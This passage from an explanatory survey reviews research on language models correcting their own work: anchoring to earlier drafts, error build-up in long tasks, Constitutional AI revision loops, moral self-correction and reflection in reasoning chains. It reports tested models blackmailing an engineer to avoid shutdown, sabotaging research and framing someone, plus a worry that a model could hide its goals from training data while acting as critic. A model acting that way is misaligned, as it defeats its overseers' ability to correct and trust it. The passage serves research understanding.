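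With wrong drafts, training raised the model's score from 17.5% to 40.6% on the AIME 2024 problems, but only from 18.8% to 20.7% on AIME 2025. Scores improved on all four mathematics sets but stayed below the clean-slate score. Here too, a remedy for rehearsal made spoiling worse. Given a correct draft, the original model scored 73.6% on AIME 2025, and the trained model scored 49.0%. This is slightly below the 51.9% that the original model reached with no draft, so training had removed the benefit of a correct draft on these problems.

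### When the visible answer is the model's own

The drafts in *Contextual Drag* had no named author. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model sees an answer that the conversation presents as its own. Experimenters can hide a model's earlier answer from it by deleting the answer from the context, which they can't do with people, who usually remember what they answered.

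The main experiment used Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. The model chose between two possible latitudes for a city. It then received the question again, with its first answer either visible or replaced by "xx", and made a final choice. The second prompt could also include advice attributed to another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer.

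Averaged over all types of advice, Gemma changed its first answer 13.1% of the time when it could see that answer and 32.5% of the time when it couldn't. When the adviser gave no answer, Gemma never changed a visible answer, while OpenAI's GPT-4o changed 0.7% of visible answers and 35.2% of hidden ones.

Changing answers less often is not a fault in itself, because chance affects each choice at the settings used and a visible answer may prevent pointless switching. Changes in confidence give clearer evidence of a bias. Kumaran and colleagues calculated confidence from the probabilities that the model assigned to the two options, after adjusting them to match its actual accuracy. Seeing its first answer raised Gemma's confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points, although the answer contained no new information about the city.

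There are several possible reasons, and Kumaran and colleagues tested three of them on Gemma.

To test whether the model was just copying the visible answer without rereading the question, the researchers switched to a task it always got right: saying which of two two-digit numbers was even. In some trials, they replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. A model that only copied would keep both kinds of answer equally often. This model changed the planted wrong answer 74.5% of the time and its own right answer 8.8% of the time, so it must have taken the question into account. The visible answer could still have influenced it, since it kept about a quarter of the planted wrong answers even though its own first answers were always right.

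One experiment counts against another possible explanation, that text in the context outweighs knowledge stored in the model's weights. Kumaran and colleagues invented 400 cities with four-letter names and put all their latitudes in the prompt, so that both the evidence and the first answer were in the context. The model changed its answer 17.2% of the time when its first answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden. The effect was about as large as with real cities.

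Finally, the researchers told the model that the visible answer came from a different language model. The effect disappeared: the model changed its answer in 33.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from a drive for consistency with the model's own choices. There is some room for doubt, because they also told the model that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which gave it a separate reason to discount the answer.

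This result seems to conflict with *Contextual Drag*, where anonymous drafts did a lot of harm. The likely reason is that Kumaran and colleagues showed models a single letter, which contains no reasoning to reuse and indicates only that somebody chose it, while Cheng and colleagues showed a worked solution, whose steps a model can reuse whoever wrote them. If so, a typical self-review loop has both problems, because the context contains a full draft and presents it as the model's own.

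The same experiments show why a model can seem stubborn in one conversation and pliable in the next. If *p* is the model's confidence in its answer and *a* is the accuracy of an adviser who disagrees, its confidence should fall to

*p*(1 − *a*) / (*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*a*).

A model that is 80% sure of its answer should still be about 63% sure after a 70% accurate adviser disagrees, so it should keep its answer. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, disagreement moved its confidence 2.58 times as far on average as the formula allows, and it switched in 85.0% of cases, compared with 39.2% when the answer was visible. Seeing its answer therefore partly offset Gemma's overreaction to criticism. GPT-4o got almost no such protection, and switched in 83.8% of cases even when its answer was visible.

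### Errors that build up over a long task

An AI system working through a long job has many of its earlier outputs in its context, and some of them will be wrong. Even if mistakes were independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time would have only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without one. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that models become more likely to make mistakes once their context contains earlier ones. They call this self-conditioning.

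The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The score for each turn depended only on whether the model had updated the previous total correctly. If an earlier mistake had left the total at 43 instead of 40 and the next number was 17, the correct answer was 60. An earlier mistake therefore could not lower later scores just by carrying through the arithmetic.

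Accuracy fell as the conversation went on, but long contexts are hard for models even without earlier mistakes in them. To separate the effect of length from the effect of errors, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals and measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, the largest models were still almost perfect, but their accuracy dropped as the share of planted errors rose. Larger models handled long conversations better, but their size did not protect them from the effect of the errors.

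Sinha and colleagues trace this to how models learn to continue text. A model tends to do a task well when the prompt contains examples of it done well, and a history full of mistakes may serve as bad examples. They consider their result consistent with the earlier work on snowballing.

Reasoning models behaved differently. When Qwen3 models wrote out their thinking before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. One is that training that rewards correct results may make models less likely to continue whatever pattern is in the context. The other is that the setup removed the thinking from earlier turns, and the new thinking did not refer back to the earlier answers.

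Yet Qwen3-32B, also with thinking switched on, scored more than 20 points lower on the AIME 2025 problems when its context included a single wrong draft. Thinking therefore does not protect a model from every kind of error in its context. The planted errors in the running-total task were bare numbers that the model could ignore, whereas those in *Contextual Drag* were whole solutions to the problem at hand, and the prompt included an instruction to consider them. Cheng and colleagues suggest that failed attempts inside one long chain of reasoning could have a similar effect.

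Asking for self-checks did not reliably help with the running total either. Sinha and colleagues told the models to recheck the total on every turn before adding the next number. Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the checks used up the context and accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models improved very little and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context worked better, which was possible because this task needs only the latest total. Programming also depends on earlier edits, so discarding them would soon cause problems.

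Sinha and colleagues roughly estimated how often this happens in practice by reading annotated records of failed runs on three tests of AI agents. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. This is much weaker evidence than the running-total experiment, because the readers were looking for the pattern and had no planted errors or control.

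### Repeated mistakes and narrower answers

In a conversation, the same mistake may appear several times before anyone objects. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) imitated this with scripted conversations in which the user asks a question, the model gives a wrong answer, and the exchange repeats up to ten times before the model generates its own answer. In other conversations, the user suggested the wrong answer. The paper uses "pigeonholing" to mean the way such contexts push a model into a narrow set of responses.

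Nam and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 43 problems about shapes. Wrong answers attributed to the model's earlier turns lowered accuracy by an average of 37%, and wrong suggestions from the user lowered it by 39%. The proprietary models in *Contextual Drag* lost much less. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, lost only about four points on AIME 2025 with one wrong draft. The losses on the shape problems may be larger partly because Nam and colleagues limited how long Gemini could think and did not ask the models to check the earlier answers.

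They looked more closely at seven open-weight models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using GPQA questions and planting one of the wrong options at random. If the planted option had no influence, about a third of the models' wrong answers would match it, because each question has three wrong options. For Gemma 2 9B, the share was 69.9% after two planted mistakes, 90.0% after five and 99.0% after ten. The share also rose for the other six models. How well a model could answer a question without the planted mistakes was a poor predictor of whether it would still get it right with them.

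The models also became more confident, in the sense that their answers varied less. Nam and colleagues asked each question 50 times and calculated the entropy of the answers, which is a measure of their spread. If *pᵢ* is the share of answers that choose option *i*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*.

An even spread over four options gives 2, an even split between two gives 1, and 50 identical answers give 0. For Gemma 2 9B, the average was 0.864 with no planted answers, 0.457 after two wrong ones and 0 after ten, which means the model then gave the same answer to a question all 50 times. Someone who checked that answer by asking again in the same conversation would see perfect agreement and might take it for confirmation. The experiment did not measure whether the model would write that it was certain.

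Seeing correct answers also narrowed the range of answers the model gave, which is harmless in a multiple-choice test but less so when a task has many good solutions. On three of five programming problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the same program 50 times out of 50 after seeing a working solution five times. Without that solution, it wrote between 3 and 27 different programs for those problems.

These conversations are somewhat artificial. Few users ask the same question ten times without commenting on the answers, and a model could reasonably treat such a history as a pattern to continue. But the effect was already clear after one or two mistakes, which is common in real conversations.

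Nam and colleagues then trained three small models on questions with planted mistakes, rewarding right answers. Gemma 2 2B, after three planted mistakes, scored 88.3% on a set of school science questions, compared with 70.9% after the same training without planted mistakes. Qwen3-4B improved on social reasoning but not on science and logic, where it was already doing better. The training did not necessarily make the models better at correcting themselves over several real attempts. It taught them to ignore planted mistakes on questions they could often answer anyway, but a model that doesn't know how to solve a question still won't have a solution if it ignores its first attempt.

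## Critique and revision under a written constitution

Developers also use self-review to produce training data. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model revise its own harmful answers and then trained on the revisions. The Anthropic researchers wanted an assistant that would decline harmful requests and explain why, without paying people to label thousands of answers as harmful. They wrote a short list of principles, which they called a constitution, and a few worked examples. The model used these to assess harmfulness, although people still judged which answers were helpful.

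### From a harmful draft to a training example

The process starts with a model trained to be helpful but not harmless, so it often complies with harmful requests. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers ask the model to identify how its answer is harmful, unethical or illegal. The model replies that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might break the law. They then ask it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the new answer advises against hacking.

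The revision then becomes the draft for another round. Bai and colleagues ran four rounds for each request and drew one of 16 principles at random for each round. Many of the principles described harm in general terms, and others covered particular kinds of harm. The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, or the reverse, so the prompts included examples of critiques and revisions.

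The researchers used 182,831 requests. People had written 42,496 of them to provoke bad answers, and a language model wrote the rest. Finally, the researchers trained a model that had no previous training as an assistant on the requests paired with revisions from all four rounds, along with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful. These examples left out the critiques, so a mistaken critique could affect the new model only through the revision that followed it.

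In a later stage, the new model writes two answers to each harmful request, and a feedback model picks the less harmful one according to a principle. These choices, together with human judgements of helpfulness, train a preference model that scores answers, and reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to score higher. Human raters found the resulting assistant much less harmful than the one trained on revisions alone. Too much of this training made it preachy and led it to add stock reassurances to its answers. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, the probabilities it gave the two answers were close to 0% or 100%, so the researchers restricted them to between 40% and 60%.

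### Scores after each revision

Bai and colleagues scored the drafts and revisions with preference models trained on human judgements. Harmlessness scores rose with every revision, while helpfulness scores fell. The researchers also read samples and found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm, and later revisions improved the responses only slightly. They warn that higher scores are less reliable, which makes the later gains less certain than the first.

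"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" tested whether the model needed to write a critique before revising by asking it to revise directly. Smaller models produced less harmful revisions when they wrote a critique first. For large models, the critique made no noticeable difference.

The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, even those from the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters. In one example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The model gives some tips, then rightly criticises them for encouraging theft. Its first revision says stealing is against the law, advises against it and suggests food banks. In its second critique, the model calls this answer perfect. In the third, it calls for a statement that theft is illegal, although both earlier revisions contained one. In the fourth, it objects that talk of illegality may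 be too intense for young children, and the final revision no longer mentions the law.

Nothing in the conversation suggests that the user is a child, but the review introduced this false premise, and the model changed the answer to fit it. All four revisions were still far less harmful than the first draft.

### Why a wrong critique can still lead to a better answer

The likely reason is that the revision request already states the goal. A model told to remove anything harmful, unethical or illegal can do so without working out exactly what was wrong with the draft. A harmful request also has a safe standard reply, which is to decline and explain. Mathematics has no equivalent, and telling a model to give the correct price does not help it discover that the coupon is applied before the discount.

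The choice of requests helped too, because Bai and colleagues picked ones that tended to provoke harmful answers. Most drafts therefore needed changing, and revision could spoil few good ones. *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) protects good drafts by having the model rate its draft from 1 to 5 on each principle and revise only if a rating falls below 3. This also saves computation, but a violation that the model fails to notice stays in the draft.

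Stating the goal does not always make a model's review effective. Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tried one round of critique and revision on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first suppressed the models' tendency to refuse, so that any improvement would come from the review, and then gave each model 90 harmful requests. The two models based on Llama improved most, especially a version of DeepSeek-R1 that reasons before it answers. In several categories, none of its revisions were harmful.

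Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 improved much less, mainly because their critiques often didn't identify the harm. Some critiques even suggested ways to improve the harmful answer. The revision prompt instructed the models to refuse harmful requests but also to take the critique into account, so a critique that approved the draft worked against refusal. When Llama-3.1 failed, it tended to have identified the problem but added warnings to the harmful content instead of removing it.

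The alteration may explain part of the difference between models. It had little effect on the Llama models' scores in general tests, but Qwen-2.5 fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to chance, on a test of everyday moral judgement. It now nearly always answered no when asked whether an action was wrong, yet it could still pick out harmful behaviour in a multiple-choice test. The model had kept this knowledge but did not use it when writing an open-ended critique.

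A good critique does not guarantee a good revision. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) reports that, in tests on writing tasks, a critique's usefulness depended on which model had to revise the work.

### Moral self-correction

Other researchers have studied more closely how a general instruction can improve an answer, which they call moral self-correction. Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) found in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* that models could avoid harmful outputs when told to, and that this ability appeared at about 22 billion parameters. Later work found the ability in much smaller models. Much of this later work comes from a group at Michigan State University, which has investigated whether the models recognise what they are correcting.

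Many of these experiments use questions about stereotypes. In one question, Mark and Margaret see a small child crying alone in a playground, and the model has to say which of them lacks empathy. The right answer is that nobody can tell. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, gave Mistral-7B questions of this kind. On questions about age, the share of unbiased answers rose from 58.6% to 87.0% after five rounds of instructions to avoid bias. With comments from a separate DeepSeek model, the share reached 98.8%.

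Because the researchers kept only ambiguous questions, "not answerable" was always the right choice. A model could therefore do well by choosing it whenever the prompt mentioned stereotypes, without identifying any stereotype.

*Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of such shortcuts. For questions that models had successfully corrected, the researchers separately asked them, yes or no, whether a text contained a stereotype about a particular group. The models were right in 66.6% of cases for gender, 64.9% for age and 63.2% for nationality, where guessing would get about half right. The researchers also trained small models on short texts about stereotypes. Removing the sentence that identified the stereotype usually improved self-correction, while removing the sentence about how to act made it much worse.

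The results for toxic language are similar but harder to interpret. In the Mistral-7B experiments, the researchers showed the model two of its own answers from the same series of revisions and asked which was less toxic. The model chose correctly less often than its self-correction reduced toxicity. However, the two answers may have differed very little, so even a model that recognises toxicity well could find the choice difficult.

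In *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024) measured how closely a model's internal activity matched a pattern associated with toxic text, on a scale from 0 to 2. In the later layers, the instructions lowered this measure only from about 1.03 to 0.98, even though the answers became less toxic. They therefore proposed that moral self-correction is superficial, with the model reaching a better answer while most of the toxic associations stay in place. The evidence is suggestive, but a small change in one internal measure may be enough to change which words the model picks.

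Repeating the instruction helps only up to a point. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025), answers to multiple-choice questions about bias stopped improving after one round, and toxicity levelled off after about six. The model's answers also became less varied. When the researchers inserted immoral instructions in the second, fifth and eighth rounds, the internal measure of toxicity jumped immediately, even after rounds of moral instructions. The instructions determine where the process settles, so a stable answer doesn't show that the model has found and removed a fault.

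### When a mistake enters the weights

If a model misses a mistake when reviewing its answer, the mistake affects only that conversation, and the user can start a new one. But if developers train the model on the reviewed answer, the mistake becomes more likely in every later conversation. Starting over then helps much less, because the model can make the mistake even when its context contains only the question.

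Suppose the shop in the coupon example trains its model on a thousand reviewed answers, most of which take the discount first. The new model will learn the wrong order. If it then writes and reviews the next batch of training answers, even fewer will likely have the right order.

People knew long before Constitutional AI that training on machine-made labels could cause this kind of amplification. Soon after Constitutional AI appeared, some people warned that it could also affect the alignment of language models, though they conceded that experiments on language models had so far found more benefit than harm. In the worst case, a model with harmful goals could use its role as critic to keep evidence of those goals out of the training data. Bai and colleagues raised a related concern that reducing the need for human feedback makes it easier to release systems that people have not observed closely.

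*Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) repeated the method on a small scale with Llama 3-8B and found both a benefit and a harm. The first stage used 10,000 revised conversations, and the second used 5,000 pairs of answers, with GPT-4o choosing the better answer in each pair. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%, a relative drop of about 40%. The average score on a test of general conversation also fell by 9.8%, from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10, with most of the loss in the second turn.

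The final model also showed signs of collapse. It could not end an answer properly and kept offering further help and wishing the user a great day. Zhang traced this to the first stage, where many of the model's revisions contained repeated emojis. The principles were about harm, so a critique based on them would not necessarily flag emojis. Training then amplified this minor fault into the repetition of whole sentences.

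Zhang suggested cleaning the revisions with a stronger model and later did so in *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*. GPT-4o-mini removed repeated sentences, emojis and broken endings, but had to leave each answer's meaning and any refusal unchanged. It cleaned the data before each of the two training stages because the newly trained model could introduce new repetition.

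This time training was stable, and its measurements showed no sign of collapse. The model's agreement with GPT-4o's choices rose from 31.6% to 67.6%, and the variety of its output fell only slightly. These results are encouraging, but Zhang had not yet run the planned tests of repetition, safety and helpfulness on the finished models. The second run also used nearly twice as many preference pairs, so cleaning was not the only difference.

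Zhang concluded from the first run that self-improvement may emerge only in larger models. But the second run suggests that small models can benefit from their own revisions if something else removes the faults they miss.

### How developers train principles now

Anthropic still trains Claude on answers that Claude has revised under a constitution. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe changes they made after Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Their main measure was the average rate of misbehaviour in three such tests, on blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 started at 22%.

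Their most efficient training set consisted of conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. Claude wrote the user's request, improved it and drafted a reply. It then reviewed the whole conversation with the relevant part of the constitution in its context and rewrote the reply. Training on the finished conversations reduced misbehaviour to about 1%. Without the final rewrite, the rate was 19%, so most of the benefit depended on that step. Not improving the user's request raised the rate to only 2%, a difference that could be chance.

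This is much stronger evidence for self-revision than a higher score on the revisions themselves would be, because the tests involved situations quite unlike the training conversations. It is unclear from the comparison why the rewrite worked so well, because Claude had both a second attempt and the exact text of the principles, and either could have helped.

The choice of reviewer mattered as well. Kutasov and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to write the conversations because the more capable Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the behaviour they wanted to remove. In another experiment, they trained on about 10,000 conversations in which the model had an opportunity to misbehave, similar to those in the tests, and did not take it. This lowered misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Selecting the conversations with Anthropic's preference model worked even less well. The researchers think this model,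 like Claude at the time, was poor at judging proper behaviour in such situations, so the filter may have had the same weakness as the model it was supposed to improve.

Kutasov and colleagues reduced the rate to about 3% by adding instructions that led Claude to discuss its values in the training answers, then deleting the instructions before training. Reasons seem to matter more here than in the 2022 comparison of critiqued and direct revisions, but the two results are compatible. Bai and colleagues discarded the critiques before training and compared only how harmful the revisions were, while Kutasov and colleagues left the reasons in the answers and tested what the model learned from them.

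Anthropic combines this method with reinforcement learning and training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems. Kutasov and colleagues caution that their tests cover a limited set of situations and cannot rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere.

Some developers have people or other models revise a model's answers, rather than the model itself. *Thomson* (2026) describes a training process in which human experts edit some of the model's answers to fit a constitution, and three other models rewrite the rest. Another model discards revisions that are outdated or evasive, or that refuse to answer.

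*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind *Reflect*, instead trains models to review each answer as they write it, using principles supplied at the time. The model writes a draft, a critique and a final answer in one response. During training, a judge model rewards it if the final answer is better than the draft. The judge also compares the draft with one from the untrained model, since otherwise the model could earn the reward by writing bad drafts that were easy to improve.

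Claude Opus 4.8, the evaluation judge, compared answers from the trained Tulu-3-8B with answers from the original model prompted to critique and revise. It preferred the trained model's answers in 86.9% of comparisons. When the original Tulu model served as the judge during training, the figure was 79.7%, up from 64.4% before reinforcement learning. A model's own judgement can therefore provide a useful training signal, although GPT-4.1 wrote the critiques and revisions for the first phase of training.

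Part of the improvement came from the trained models revising more often. They revised more than 90% of their drafts on these tests. When the researchers counted only cases where both methods had revised, Olmo-3-7B's win rate fell from 66.8% to 55.0%, which is not clearly better than chance, while Tulu's stayed high at 82.9%. People can read the critiques to see how a model applied each principle, but Bell and colleagues could not rule out that the final answer sometimes departs from the reasoning written above it.

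## Reflection steps in reasoning models

Reasoning models review their own work without being asked. Before giving its final reply, a model such as DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning in a long chain of thought. There it may reach an answer, write "wait", go over the problem again and reach another answer. A reflection step is a part of the chain of thought that re-examines an answer the model has already reached.

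### Long reasoning and re-checking

Long reasoning is clearly valuable. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 solved 3.3% of the 2024 AIME problems when it had to answer immediately, even with a vote among 64 attempts, and 76.7% when it could reason first. In *TuringSpace*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 125 puzzles solved by clicking and dragging on a screen. Moving from the lowest to the highest thinking setting raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's score from 29.6% to 74.4% and GPT-6 Astra's from 67.2% to 83.2%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's score hardly changed.

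These comparisons cover everything the model writes, and more than half of that usually comes before its first answer, so they don't show whether reviewing a finished answer helps. To find out, researchers have to locate the first answer in the chain and see what happens to it afterwards.

### Finding the answers inside the reasoning

Kang and colleagues numbered the lines of each chain of thought and gave them to a second model along with the question. The second model listed every line that stated an answer, or that left only a trivial step such as simplifying a fraction. A separate program then marked each answer right or wrong. Suppose a model works out $64 in the coupon example, checks the subtraction and gets $64 again, then rereads the shop's terms and gets $70. The list would be $64, $64, $70, which counts as two reflections, one that keeps the wrong answer and one that corrects it.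 People checked 426 of the extracted answers and accepted 94%.

The researchers tested eight open models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, using 3,427 reasoning chains from each on five sets of mathematics problems. Over 90% of the reflections confirmed an earlier answer, and usually less than 2% corrected one. The text after the first answer accounted for between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by about 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points.

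The models also reflected more on easier problems. Magistral-Small stated an answer 9.3 times per problem on MATH-500, the easiest set, and about four times on the AIME problems. In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) reduced such reflection by blocking the word "wait" whenever a model gave it a low probability. This shortened the output of five models by 8% to 19% at nearly the same accuracy.

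### After a wrong first answer

These models' first answers were right on 61% to 89% of problems, so most reflections had nothing to correct, and confirming a right answer is not a failure. The 2% figure would be low even for a perfect reviewer. Suppose a model answers 100 problems, gets 90 right at first and reflects five times on each. If it corrects all ten mistakes, only 10 of its 500 reflections, or 2%, are corrective.

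The share of wrong first answers that end up right is a more useful figure. The last column below gives a rough minimum for this share, based on the accuracies that Kang and colleagues published. It divides the gain in accuracy by the share of first answers that were wrong. The true figures are probably a little higher, because some right answers became wrong along the way.

| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Wrong first answers recovered, net |
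|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% |
| Magistral-Small | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% |

So re-checking does more than the 2% figure suggests, but it still fails to correct most wrong answers. It may help more on easy problems: Qwen3-8B recovered two-thirds of its wrong first answers on MATH-500 and almost none on AIME 2024. But that contrast is unreliable. If the extractor mistakes an intermediate figure for an answer, the model will appear to have corrected an error it didn't make, and MATH-500 had so few real errors that such cases could account for much of the apparent recovery. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, it lost 4.2 points on AIME 2024, far more than the 0.4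 points implied by the extracted answers. Across all five sets it lost 3.8 points, close to the expected 3.5.

*FoE* (Jiang, Dong et al., 2026) compares the first full solution in a chain with the alternatives that follow it. Its percentages leave out cases where both were right, so the recovery rate can be calculated from them but the harm rate can't. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2025, 79.9% of the remaining cases stayed wrong and 7.1% went from wrong to right, so the model fixed about 8% of its wrong first solutions. Across five models and two tests, the recovery rate ranges from 1% to 8%.

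Jiang and colleagues also counted more spoilings than corrections in each of these tests, whereas Kang and colleagues found a small average gain for every model. The two groups divided the reasoning differently, which may account for some of the conflict. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) provide more direct evidence on spoiling in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*. They found 379 points at which a small DeepSeek model would have given the right answer if stopped, and let it continue four times from each. On average, the model lost the right answer in only 3.6% of continuations, and at 348 of the points it never lost it.

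*ARBOR* (2026) reports that between a sixth and a third of failed chains had contained a correct solution. This sounds much worse than the previous result, but both can be true because the *ARBOR* figure covers only failed chains. If 80 of 100 attempts succeed and 4 of the 20 failures passed through a right answer, those 4 are a fifth of the failures but only about 5% of the 84 attempts that ever reached a right answer.

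At 90 of the points, Zhou and colleagues also inserted a sentence in which the model appeared to notice an error and gave a wrong answer instead. The model was right only 32.2% of the time when it had to answer immediately. When it could keep reasoning, it was right 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the inserted sentence. This is good evidence that further reasoning can repair an error. The repair was fairly easy, however, because the model's earlier reasoning toward the right answer was still in the context. In the experiments on contextual drag, the context contained a complete wrong solution instead.

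Reasoning models also seem to recover from mistakes better than ordinary ones on some tasks. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, compared reasoning and ordinary models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using GPT-4o to look for faults in their working. When GPT-4o found at least one fault on MATH-500, the reasoning models still gave the right answer 40.8% of the time, compared with 17.8% for the ordinary models. On a logic test, the ordinary models did better, at 24.5% to 11.1%. These figures overstate how often models correct themselves, because the faults include lucky guesses, where the answer is right despite bad reasoning that the model never fixed.

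### What models learn from reflections

Models improve when developers train them on chains full of reflections, which is odd if reflections correct so little. To investigate this, Kang and colleagues collected correct chains that stated the right answer more than six times. They made six training sets of 28 million tokens each, cutting the chains after the first answer for the first set, after the second answer for the second set, and so on. Because chains with more reflections were longer, the last set covered only about half as many problems as the first.

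The researchers trained two ordinary models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on these sets. Models trained on chains cut at the sixth answer scored 4.05 points higher on average than those trained on chains cut at the first. Of that gain, 3.75 points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from what the models did afterwards. They suggest that reflections in the training data show a model several ways to solve the same problem, which helps it solve new problems at the first attempt.

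Training on examples of successful correction didn't make the model better at fixing its mistakes either. In another test, the share of training examples in which the model fixed a mistake varied from none to all, but the chance of a right answer after a wrong one stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%, with no clear trend. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect to training on reflections. It raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points in one model and 4.6 in another, but increased the gain from reflection by 0.1 and 0.3 points.

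One possible reason is that a model trained to imitate a whole chain of reasoning learns to write the mistake as well as the repair. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) describes a more direct approach: starting the model partway through a failed attempt so that it has to practise recovering.

### Why the first steps weigh so much

Much of the outcome depends on how the chain begins. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 chains per problem from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, on AIME problems that it sometimes solved. They made the model answer after its first step and compared this with its answer after the full chain. The final answer was right 79.7% of the time when the early answer was right, and 39.7% of the time when the early answer was wrong.

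Some of that gap arises because the model gets easy problems right at both points, but the gap was just as wide among the hardest problems, at 56.7% against 14.0%. A wrong early answer may also mean only that the first step hadn't got far enough. Liao and colleagues therefore ran a more controlled test. They took the text of a correct solution, changed only the final number, by 1 or 10, and used the altered text in place of the model's first step.

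| Model | Accuracy after a correct first step | After the altered step |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 100% | 85.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100% | 78.7% |

The larger models recovered far more often, but one wrong number still cut the largest model's accuracy by about a fifth. The 7-billion-parameter model did much worse than the smaller model tested by Zhou and colleagues, which nearly always overcame its planted error. The 7-billion-parameter model had harder problems to solve, and its error came at the start, before it had any correct working to return to.

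A model's own poor start similarly reduces its chance of success. *Re²* (2026) describes an experiment in which models continued from the opening part of a failed attempt. For most failed attempts, continuing from the first 20% made success markedly less likely than starting again, and longer openings reduced the chance further.

Jiang and colleagues studied how this happens by using language models to find the errors in a reasoning chain and link each one to the earlier error that probably caused it. This produced a set of trees, with the original mistakes as roots and their consequences as branches. When the researchers corrected only the branches, the root kept producing new errors. Correcting the root slowed the spread of errors, even when it already had branches.

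They also inserted messages telling Qwen3-8B that it had made an error early in its reasoning. While the model was still on its first solution, it properly fixed the error 67.1% of the time. In later solutions, 64.2% of its responses were what the researchers call fake corrections, where the wording changes but the reasoning continues from the same mistake. Another 31.1% kept the error outright, which leaves fewer than 5% as real corrections. A fake correction is clearly rehearsal, and it would fool anyone who only checked whether the model had acknowledged the error. However, the result comes from one fairly small model.

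A model may be biased toward an answer even before it writes its first reasoning step. Dang and colleagues treated the answer a model gives without reasoning as its first guess. The further this guess was from the answer the model later reached by reasoning, the longer it kept reflecting. To test whether the guess was the cause, they trained a 14-billion-parameter model on false statements about how often a letter occurs in particular words. On questions about those words, its reasoning was 28% longer than that of a model trained on false statements about other words, and its accuracy was 83.4%, compared with 89.5% for the other model. Training on true statements had the opposite effect.

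Dang and colleagues found that the model paid much more attention to the question when it was about to reflect, which may lead it to return to its first guess. Deleting the question once the model had reached an answer cut the remaining text by 31% to 53% with little loss of accuracy. However, this would be a poor way to fix a misreading, because a model that has overlooked the word "before" in the shop's terms can't find it again if the terms are gone.

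### The same kind of failure, twice

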